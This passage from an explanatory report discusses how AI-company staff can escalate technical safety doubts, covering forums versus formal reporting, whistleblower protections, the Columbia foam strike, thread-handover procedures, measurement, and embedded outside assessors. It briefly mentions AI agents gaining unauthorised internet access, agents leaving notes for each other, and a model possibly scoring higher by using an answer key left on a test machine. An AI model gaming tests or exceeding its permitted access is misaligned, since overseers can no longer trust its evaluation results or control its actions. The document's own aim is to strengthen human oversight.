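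Suppose the manager replies that there is no approval and tells her to go ahead anyway. The model isn't out yet, and the details wouldn't help an attacker. But the manager is the person she would normally tell, and he is about to break a written commitment. She should report the instruction to someone outside his chain of command. Few formal reviews would finish by Thursday, so she should also ask someone with stop authority to hold the release.

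An open post would add little, since she already has the important facts. Posting would also mean accusing a colleague in front of the whole company before anyone had heard his side.

At OpenAI, her wording could affect how quickly she gets a reply, because only misconduct reports have target reply times. Those reports also get a conflict-of-interest check before anyone investigates. The company lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern, so if the instruction looks deliberate, she should say so plainly and attach the instruction.

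She may also refuse to carry out the instruction. OpenAI bans retaliation against people for "refusing to participate in misconduct". Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* describes a similar legal rule, which forbids employers to retaliate against someone for refusing to take part in illegal activity. Skipping the test might be illegal at a large developer covered by SB 53, though she should ask a lawyer before relying on this.

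If the test appeared only on her team's checklist, skipping it might still be unwise, but the company would not have broken a public commitment. She could then post a question about the standard, such as "When can we skip this test for a minor update?", without mentioning her manager.

### How a leak can reverse the choice

The cost of a leak alone can determine which of the two channels is better for a particular doubt. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a test has a fault, and missing it would cost the company 100 units. Posting the doubt on a forum has a 40% chance of turning up the missing piece of evidence and a 10% chance of causing a leak, which is about the risk from 1,000 readers at the earlier rate of 1 in 10,000 each. The formal route has a 15% chance of turning up the evidence and a 1% chance of causing a leak.

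The value of using a channel is then

(chance of a fault × chance of finding the piece × cost of missing the fault) − (chance of a leak × cost of a leak)

| | If a leak costs 20 | If a leak costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Open forum | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Formal route | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If a leak would only be embarrassing, the forum is worth more than twice as much as the formal route. If it would expose a serious weakness, the formal route is still slightly better than silence, but posting on the forum is worse. The two channels are equally good when the harm from a leak is about 56.

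A forum post that leaves out the sensitive details may be better than either a full post or a full report through the formal route. Suppose leaving them out lowers the forum's chance of finding the missing piece from 40% to 30%, but also lowers the harm a leak would do from 200 to 20. The post is then worth 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 1 for the formal report.

The comparison assumes that someone fixes the fault once the missing piece is found. This favors the forum, where nobody has to act. If readers' discoveries led to a fix only half the time, the forum would be worth 4 − 2 = 2 when the harm from a leak is set at 20, less than the formal route's 2.8. With these numbers, the forum is the better choice only if the chance of a fix is at least 60%. The formula also leaves out the time that reviewers and readers spend, which could easily outweigh an advantage of one or two units.

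Most employees couldn't estimate these figures for a real doubt, but they can often tell whether a leak would be embarrassing or dangerous, and that may be enough to choose a channel.

### Should people post first or file first?

The best reason to post a doubt on the open forum before escalating it is that a colleague may be able to resolve it. Someone who recognises a logging fault, for example, can settle in five minutes what a panel might take weeks to investigate. If nobody can explain the problem, the thread still gives reviewers more evidence than one person had.

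Raising a doubt as a group can also protect people. The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees considering speaking out, includes the advice that "It's hard to discredit 10, 40 people." But the first person to post is alone until others join her, and they may not. Colleagues who agree with her only in private give her little protection.

Filing a formal report before posting in an open forum keeps the details among fewer people and gives someone a duty to respond. It also creates a dated record that the employee raised the concern before any dispute about her work began. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* advises that authorised channels, such as a confidential report to a government agency or one made through a lawyer, help people keep their legal protection and avoid breaking trade secret laws. A company's internal procedure may offer less protection, so she should find out who will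 see the report before she sends it.

Some lawyers urge caution about all internal procedures. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In 2021, people had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases, but 95% of the retaliation the SEC documented was against people who had first reported internally.

The two figures describe different groups, since one covers successful cases and the other covers retaliation. They therefore can't be combined to show that people who started internally suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of everyone else ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3). Employers also can't easily punish someone for a confidential report to a regulator if they don't know about it. The figures suggest that telling a company can be risky, but they give no reason to prefer a forum to a formal route, since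 both are internal and a forum post usually carries the author's name.

Posting first therefore makes sense when the answers to the first four questions are all "no", as they probably are for most everyday doubts about tests and logs. If any answer is "yes", the time saved by posting first is rarely worth the risk.

### Doubts that fit both channels

Resolving some doubts requires both a missing fact and a prompt decision. For example, an employee may suspect that a shared tool is spoiling the results of several tests, one of which supports a release next week. She can file the full evidence through the formal escalation route and post a version without the sensitive parts on the company-wide forum.

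Using both channels can be worthwhile even when a leak would do little harm. With the invented numbers above and the harm from a leak set at 20, the two channels together would find the missing piece 49% of the time if they worked independently. Their combined value would be about 7.6, compared with 6 for the forum alone. The extra 1.6 could justify filling in a short form, though perhaps not a long one.

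When an employee raises a doubt both on the forum and in a formal report, forum readers may assume the reviewers are dealing with it, while the reviewers wait for the thread to produce an answer. She can reduce this risk by linking to the thread in her report and saying in the thread that a review has begun. If the report is anonymous, she shouldn't link the two, because the post would reveal who filed it.

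### Staff who can't judge the danger

A new employee who finds 12 strange files may not know whether they are routine or an emergency. She can still notice that an agent has internet access it shouldn't have. To judge how dangerous the files are, she can ask an experienced colleague with no stake in the release, "If this is real, what is the worst it could do?"

She also doesn't need to be certain before reporting a concern. In the survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause to believe something is wrong. The companies' answers show what their policies promise, not how managers behave.

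If she would rather not ask anyone at work, AIWI's *Third Opinion* offers advice from outside experts. She submits a question through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from. She and AIWI then choose independent experts, and AIWI arranges an anonymous exchange. The service is for people who want to know whether a worry is serious without revealing confidential information. *Launching Third Opinion*, which announced the service, argues that people working at the frontier may be able to spot worrying developments first.

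The requirement to leave out confidential details also limits the service. An expert can explain why agents that leave notes for each other might be dangerous, but can't tell her whether these 12 files are such notes. She has to be careful with her wording, because OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Arranging the exchange takes time, so the service can't replace calling the on-call team when something is going wrong.

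### When staff don't trust the formal route

A well-written procedure is of little use if people are afraid to use it. AIWI reports evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's whistleblowing policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish these policies. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company. That company's employees could reasonably wonder how it would respond if one of them complained.

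Someone in this position may still find a recipient she trusts, such as a board member. She may also prefer an anonymous tool run by another firm, such as the NAVEX tool Anthropic uses for reports about its scaling policy. OpenAI runs its Integrity Line itself, but says it has no access to the metadata that could identify an anonymous caller. LawAI warns that SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify who filed an anonymous report.

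If the details are safe to share, she can post on the company-wide forum instead and let colleagues see how the company responds. Setting up a private group chat for worried colleagues on another app is risky. OpenAI's list of security misconduct includes "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels", so a manager could punish her for the chat without mentioning her concern.

She can also go to an outside authority. OpenAI's policy allows staff to do this without telling the company first, and gives the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline as an example. But in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of staff at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no sample size. After the survey, the Attorney General's office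 announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Ganz and Koch also suggest that American staff might turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel.

An employee who reports to any of these should write for a reader who has never seen a training log. An official can check a claim like "The company's framework requires this test, my manager told me on Monday to skip it, and the release is on Thursday." If she writes instead that "the evaluation coverage for the new checkpoint is inadequate," officials may not understand her, as she feared.

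## Moving a doubt from discussion to decision, and checking that this works

By Friday, the engineer has probably got all she can from her thread about the three odd runs. Hundreds of colleagues can see that nobody has explained the missing log lines and that the release is six days away. Any of them could take the question to the person who approves the release, but nobody has, perhaps because each reader thinks someone else already did.

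### Why readers leave it to someone else

In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) tested whether employees speak up less when they believe that others know about the same problem. The University of Maryland's business school, where some of the research took place, summarizes the three studies (Maryland Smith (2019)). In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, each employee was less willing to raise a problem when several knew about it. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults had similar results.

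The result held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. So even if a company made people feel safe and convinced them that speaking up would help, problems that everyone knows about could still go unreported.

Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is most likely when a person's colleagues get on well with managers, because she can assume that one of them will pass the message on. If a well-connected researcher comments on the engineer's thread, other readers may feel even less need to act. But none of the three studies involved a forum with thousands of readers, and the survey could show only a correlation.

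The volunteer's dilemma is a simple game theory model of the problem. Suppose everyone in a group gains 10 units if at least one person reports a fault, but anyone who reports it loses 1 unit. Someone who knows she is alone will report it, because she gains 9 units overall. In a larger group, she would rather someone else did it.

If everyone follows the same strategy, each person must find reporting and waiting equally attractive, or they would all do the same thing. That happens when the chance that all the others stay silent is 1 in 10, the ratio of what a person loses by reporting to what they gain if someone reports. If q is each person's chance of staying silent and n is the size of the group, then qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.1, and the chance that nobody reports is qⁿ.

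| People who know | Each person's chance of staying silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 77% | 8% |
| 100 | 98% | nearly 10% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | nearly 10% |

In this model, telling more people never makes a report more likely. The risk of silence also rises with the trouble of reporting. If reporting took 5 units of trouble instead of 1, a fault known to a large group would go unreported about half the time. Making one person responsible brings the company back to the first row of the table.

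This seems to contradict the example of the 60 worried engineers, who kept quiet because each thought few others agreed with her. The cases differ in how many people have to speak. One person is enough to pass on a fact, so reporting it feels unnecessary when others know it too. An engineer is more willing to challenge a release if she knows others agree, because a challenge might take twenty people. A company that publishes a count of worried staff may therefore get more objections but fewer reports of facts, unless it also says who will do the reporting.

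*Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports that, in both an experiment and a repeated workplace survey, employees who saw a colleague speak up felt inspired and became more likely to do so themselves. A good first post may prompt more posts in the same way, but somebody still has to take them to a decision-maker.

### The foam that hit *Columbia*

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank. It struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2013), a teaching case based on the accident board's report. NASA's engineers had just over two weeks to turn their shared worry about the strike into a decision.

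Photo analysts soon confirmed the foam strike and emailed a report with video clips to staff across NASA and its contractors, according to the board's account in Spaceflight Now. But the analysts could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Military equipment might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit, and the board counted three requests for such pictures. The first went to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager with the necessary security clearance, who agreed to look into it.

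Four days into the flight, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha emailed the Johnson Space Center to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* recounts that he got no answer.

Rocha also helped lead the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike. His team's request for pictures went up through Johnson's engineering department instead of the chain of command for the flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), managers therefore saw it as something the engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, tried to find out who had an official requirement for pictures but didn't ask the Debris Assessment Team. She found no requirement, and NASA withdrew its request to the military.

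This meant the engineers had to show that the pictures were necessary, but they needed the pictures to show how serious the damage was. Rocha wrote an email objecting strongly to the refusal but never sent it. The managers later heard a short spoken summary of the team's analysis and concluded that the foam did not endanger the flight. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

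Experience had made the managers less worried about foam than they should have been. NASA had designed the shuttle on the assumption that no significant debris would hit it, yet workers had to replace more than 300 tiles after *Columbia*'s first flight in 1981. Each time a shuttle returned safely after a foam strike, the strikes seemed more like a maintenance problem and less like a danger.

The board found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine what the foam had done, according to Spaceflight Now's list of its findings. This suggests that NASA's main problem was in using its evidence, since the strike was common knowledge among the engineers, although the adequacy of the information is easier to assert after an accident.

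A forum would have helped if both Ham and the Debris Assessment Team had read it. Ham could have posted "Who needs these pictures, and why?" and got an answer from Rocha within the hour. Anyone reading the thread could also have seen that the three requests were about the same worry.

A formal route would have had to accept an uncertain request, such as "We can't tell whether the wing is safe, and only pictures will settle it." Someone would have had to take charge of the request, ask the team what it needed and get a written decision while the crew could still be helped. Even a perfect review would have been too late if it had ended on 2 February. The board thought that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. NASA's present dissent process grew out of this accident, but a company also needs a way to move a doubt into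 such a process when the people discussing it haven't filed anything.

### A procedure for handing over a thread

A company could adopt something like this:

> Any reader can send a thread to the duty coordinator. The coordinator must also pick up a thread if it questions a test or safeguard that an upcoming decision relies on and nobody has explained the problem within two working days. Anyone who sees a safeguard failing now should call the on-call team first. By the end of the same working day, the coordinator names one owner in the thread. The owner must obtain a decision at least one working day before any release that depends on it, or within ten working days if no release does. Without a decision by then, the release waits unless the chief executive gives written reasons for going ahead. The owner posts the decision and the reasons in the thread, leaving out anything restricted.

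The trigger depends on whether someone has explained the problem and whether a decision relies on the answer. Upvotes don't count, because early votes attract later ones and an unfamiliar danger may get none. Colleagues have two days to reply, but that's too long if the release is tomorrow, so any reader can start the handover immediately.

The owner should be one person, not a team. "The testing team will look into it" recreates the volunteer's dilemma with ten people instead of 5,000. The owner must have the time and standing to get answers from the people who understand the logging software and make the decision, but she doesn't have to do either herself. The head of testing shouldn't own a doubt about his own test. The engineer who raised the doubt shouldn't own it either, because raising one would then mean volunteering for a week of extra work. If the owner falls ill or changes jobs,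 the coordinator must name a replacement.

She copies the original observation, the conditions and counts, and every reply that adds a fact, including reports from people who looked and found nothing. She leaves out the votes, the jokes and any guesses about people's motives. The engineer then checks the summary, as someone who files a dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would. She needs the copy because authors can edit their posts and some companies delete old chats.

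Readers of the thread should be able to see the question under review, the owner's name and the deadline. Restricted logs, attack methods and the identities of confidential contributors should stay in the review file. If a reply accuses a colleague of misconduct, the owner should send that part to the people who handle misconduct and keep the technical question separate, so that a slow investigation doesn't delay the technical check.

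The posted decision should include what would reopen the question and how the engineer can appeal. If the full reasons are sensitive, the owner can write "We found a fault in the test setup, and the details are restricted," and give the engineer whatever details she is cleared to read.

### The three odd runs, day by day

Suppose the engineer finds the three odd runs on Tuesday 2 June and the release is on Thursday 11 June.

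| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 June, 10:00 | She posts the three runs. |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | A colleague replies that the logger loses lines under heavy load. |
| Thursday 4 June | He checks and finds the machine was almost idle. Someone else has already wiped it. |
| Friday 5 June, 10:00 | Two working days have passed without an explanation. The coordinator picks up the thread. |
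| Friday, 15:00 | The coordinator names an owner from another department and sets a deadline of noon on Wednesday. |
| Monday 8 June | The engineer approves the summary. A reviewer who did not build the test repeats the 400 runs on a second machine. |
| Tuesday 9 June | All 400 new logs are complete. The reviewer finds that the setup program for the first machine copied the answer key onto it. |
| Wednesday 10 June, 11:00 | The person who approves the release throws out the old score and accepts the new one. |
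| Wednesday, 12:00 | The owner posts the decision. |
| Thursday 11 June | The company releases the model. |

The complete logs alone would not have settled the matter. If the problem occurred in 3 of every 400 runs on any machine, there would still be about a 5% chance of not seeing it in another 400 runs ((397 ÷ 400)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The setup program is better evidence because it explains how the model could have got the answers on one machine and not the other.

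Suppose the model scored 94% in the first test and 93% in the second, and the company requires 90%. The owner could then write:

> The first machine had the answer key on it, so we have discarded that result. The model scored 93% on a machine without the key. The release needs 90%, so it will go ahead tomorrow. We can't prove that the model used the key in those three runs. We are checking every other test that used the same setup program and will post the list by 19 June. If you have seen a missing file access on a different setup, please tell us today.

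The release went ahead on time, but the engineer's doubt was still useful. The same setup program might have put answer keys on machines for other tests, including some where a point or two would have changed the result, so the owner should keep the concern open until the list is out.

### Will people stop posting?

Automatic handover has a serious drawback. An engineer with a quick question about a log may not ask it if her post could start a review, bring in a stranger from another department and delay a colleague's release.

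In the earlier example, the company needs to hear from at least two of the four teams. If each team has a 50% chance of posting, this happens 69% of the time. If the company acts on only 40% of such threads, it catches the problem about 28% of the time instead of 69%.

Suppose automatic handover raises the chance of action from 40% to 90%, but also makes people more cautious about posting. If each team's chance of posting falls to 30%, at least two teams will post only 35% of the time, and the company will catch the problem about 31% of the time, barely more often than before. If each team's chance falls to 25%, the company will catch the problem about 24% of the time, which is less often than before.

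A company can reduce this effect by not requiring the person who posted to fill in a form or attend a meeting for a handover, and by preventing her manager from counting handovers against her in a performance review. The coordinator could also let people mark a post as a half-formed idea, which would keep it out of the automatic process unless a release depended on it.

The coordinator should normally ask the poster before starting a review, because the poster may have an explanation she hasn't shared yet. But the poster can't veto the review, because the fault could hurt people whether or not she wants to pursue it. If she is uncomfortable, the owner can pursue the observation without naming her, though colleagues who saw the thread will still know who wrote it.

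It would also help to publish the outcomes of handovers. If staff can see that most end with a harmless explanation and a thank-you, they may stop treating a review as an accusation. The company should track the number of casual technical questions for a few months after introducing the procedure. If the number drops sharply, the triggers are probably too sensitive.

### Measuring whether it works

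Time to first answer is easy to measure, but it can mislead if the company averages only the concerns that got an answer. Suppose staff raise 100 concerns in three months, of which 80 get an answer within a day and 20 never get one. The average will be a day or less, even though a fifth of the concerns went unanswered. The company should publish the share still waiting after two days and after ten. It should record the time to a decision separately, because "Thanks, we're looking into this" counts as an answer but doesn't resolve the concern.

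The share of concerns with a named owner shows whether the handover happens, but a company could reach 100% by naming one overworked person as the owner of 60 concerns. To check whether owners are doing the job, an auditor could pick ten concerns at random and ask each owner what the question is, when the decision is due and who will make it.

Practice drills test the whole path. Someone could plant a harmless log that seems to show an agent using the internet during a test that should have no internet access, then measure how long it takes for someone with the authority to stop the run to hear about it. Staff should know that the company runs drills, but not when. A few people must know about each drill so they can end it before anyone stops an expensive run or wastes a night investigating.

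A handful of successful drills doesn't prove much. If one alarm in five gets lost, a company has about a 33% chance of passing five drills in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would need 29 straight successes to be 95% confident that at least nine alarms in ten get through. A failed drill is more informative because it shows where the alarm stopped.

After the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave its mission management team structured practice, according to BTW Media. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. On that flight, in July 2005, *Discovery*'s fuel tank shed another large piece of foam. Managers who have practised hearing bad news should handle it better, but the organisation still has to fix the technical problem.

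Anonymous surveys can find doubts that never reached either channel. The most useful question is probably "In the past six months, did you have a technical doubt that you didn't raise?", followed by "Why not?" An answer such as "I assumed someone else had" suggests the bystander effect, while "I was afraid of my manager" needs a different remedy.

A low response rate can make survey results almost meaningless. If 400 of 1,000 employees reply and 40 say they held something back, the survey gives a figure of 10%. The true figure could be from 4% to 64%, depending on what the other 600 would have said. People who are afraid to speak up may also be afraid to fill in the survey.

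Finally, after every incident, reviewers should ask whether anyone had noticed the danger beforehand, as one team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board. If somebody had, the reviewers should find out whom they told and where the warning stopped. If nobody had, better channels wouldn't have prevented the incident, and the company should improve its testing or monitoring instead.

This measure tends to make reporting look worse than it is. Suppose staff notice 30 dangers in a year and report 20 of them. The company fixes 18 of those in time. The other two become incidents, along with the ten that nobody reported. Reviews of the 12 incidents would show that staff had reported only two of them (17%), though they had reported two-thirds of the dangers they noticed. To correct for this, the company should also review dangers it caught in time.

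### Why many reports can be a good sign

The number of reports is another tempting measure, but executives often misread it. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reports at public companies, using data from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for other firms. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary of research they published in full in 2020, they conclude that more reports don't necessarily mean a firm has more problems. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the system was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

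The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one company has 20 faults a month and its staff report 90% of them, while another has 60 and its staff report 10%. The first gets 18 reports and the second gets 6. An executive who compared only the report counts would think the second company was three times safer, although it has 54 unreported faults and the first has two.

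Stubben and Welch found that many executives told compliance officers their goal was zero reports. In an article that NAVEX Global (2018) republished, they point out that a company can easily achieve this by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. They also cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

Their research also gives some reason to worry about AI developers. As quoted in the trade magazine Internal Auditor, they found that firms with rapid growth, weak governance or weak internal controls were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very quickly, so a low number of reports at either company would not be very reassuring, though growth alone doesn't show that their staff report too little.

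The reports in the study may not be what prevented lawsuits, since well-run firms may both encourage reporting and avoid being sued. NAVEX sells reporting systems and benefits from the conclusion. The reports were also about matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, while a doubt about a test often involves no wrongdoing.

A system that collects reports and does little with them may do harm. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on reporting systems in organisations that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly. Technical doubts rarely call for punishment, so the closest equivalent to such an organisation is probably a company that acknowledges every concern but fixes few.

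A company should therefore read the number of reports together with its other measures. More reports, faster decisions and fewer incidents that someone had foreseen would be a very good sign. If reports rise while decisions slow down, staff may still trust the channel, but they will probably lose that trust before long.

### What outside assessors can see

All these measures come from the company, which has an interest in good results. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have announced that outside assessors will work inside their offices. These assessors could in principle check whether staff concerns get a proper answer, but the companies have brought them in mainly to study models and safeguards.

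Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit that also investigated the Hugging Face incident (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team has company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can require it to redact sensitive details. These terms are clearly better than those described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) for an earlier METR review. Those reviewers had only Anthropic's own internal report to work from, and the company could have blocked publication.

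On 5 November, METR published its first report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which findings depended on redacted material (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

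OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models and their risks (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the terms and said, "Nobody has access to internal Slack" (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

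OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as not comparable to employee-like access. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessors study | So far, how much AI speeds up research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
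| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions, plus special rules for what staff say | Redactions, and no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| What they can reveal about the limits | Whether redactions affected the findings | How redactions and refusals affected the findings | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect of redactions |

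The rules for conversations with staff matter most to an employee with a concern. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. NPR reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list.

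An OpenAI employee therefore can't count on the assessors as a confidential channel. If the engineer told Apollo that Compliance had closed her report without an answer, OpenAI would learn that she had been in touch, unless it had already approved her. After the dismissals in the autumn, which one of the three researchers attributes to his contact with METR, many people would hesitate to try. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models, but it could let them discuss how it handled a concern without naming a model.

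Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This protects Transluce's own work but doesn't make Transluce responsible for an employee's complaint.

Anthropic's plans come closest to covering internal concerns. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a role for embedded evaluators, who would "verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor key metrics". Handling staff concerns is arguably a safety practice, so METR might be able to examine it, but its first report was about something else. The fifteen interviews would probably also have missed any concern that only a few employees had raised.

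Apollo Research made a good case for a wider remit in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published before its agreement with OpenAI. It argued that many risks depend on the model itself and just as much on the procedures and norms around it, including how a company responds when the model behaves worryingly. An assessor who can test the model but can't read the thread where staff discussed its behaviour will miss part of that response.

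Either company could fix this with fairly little effort. It could let an assessor draw 30 concerns at random from the past six months, including forum threads that never became formal reports, and read everything that followed. The assessor would then publish how many concerns had an owner, how many got a decision before the release they were about, and how many of the people who raised them had heard the outcome. Competitors and attackers would learn almost nothing from those three numbers, so the company would have little reason to redact them.
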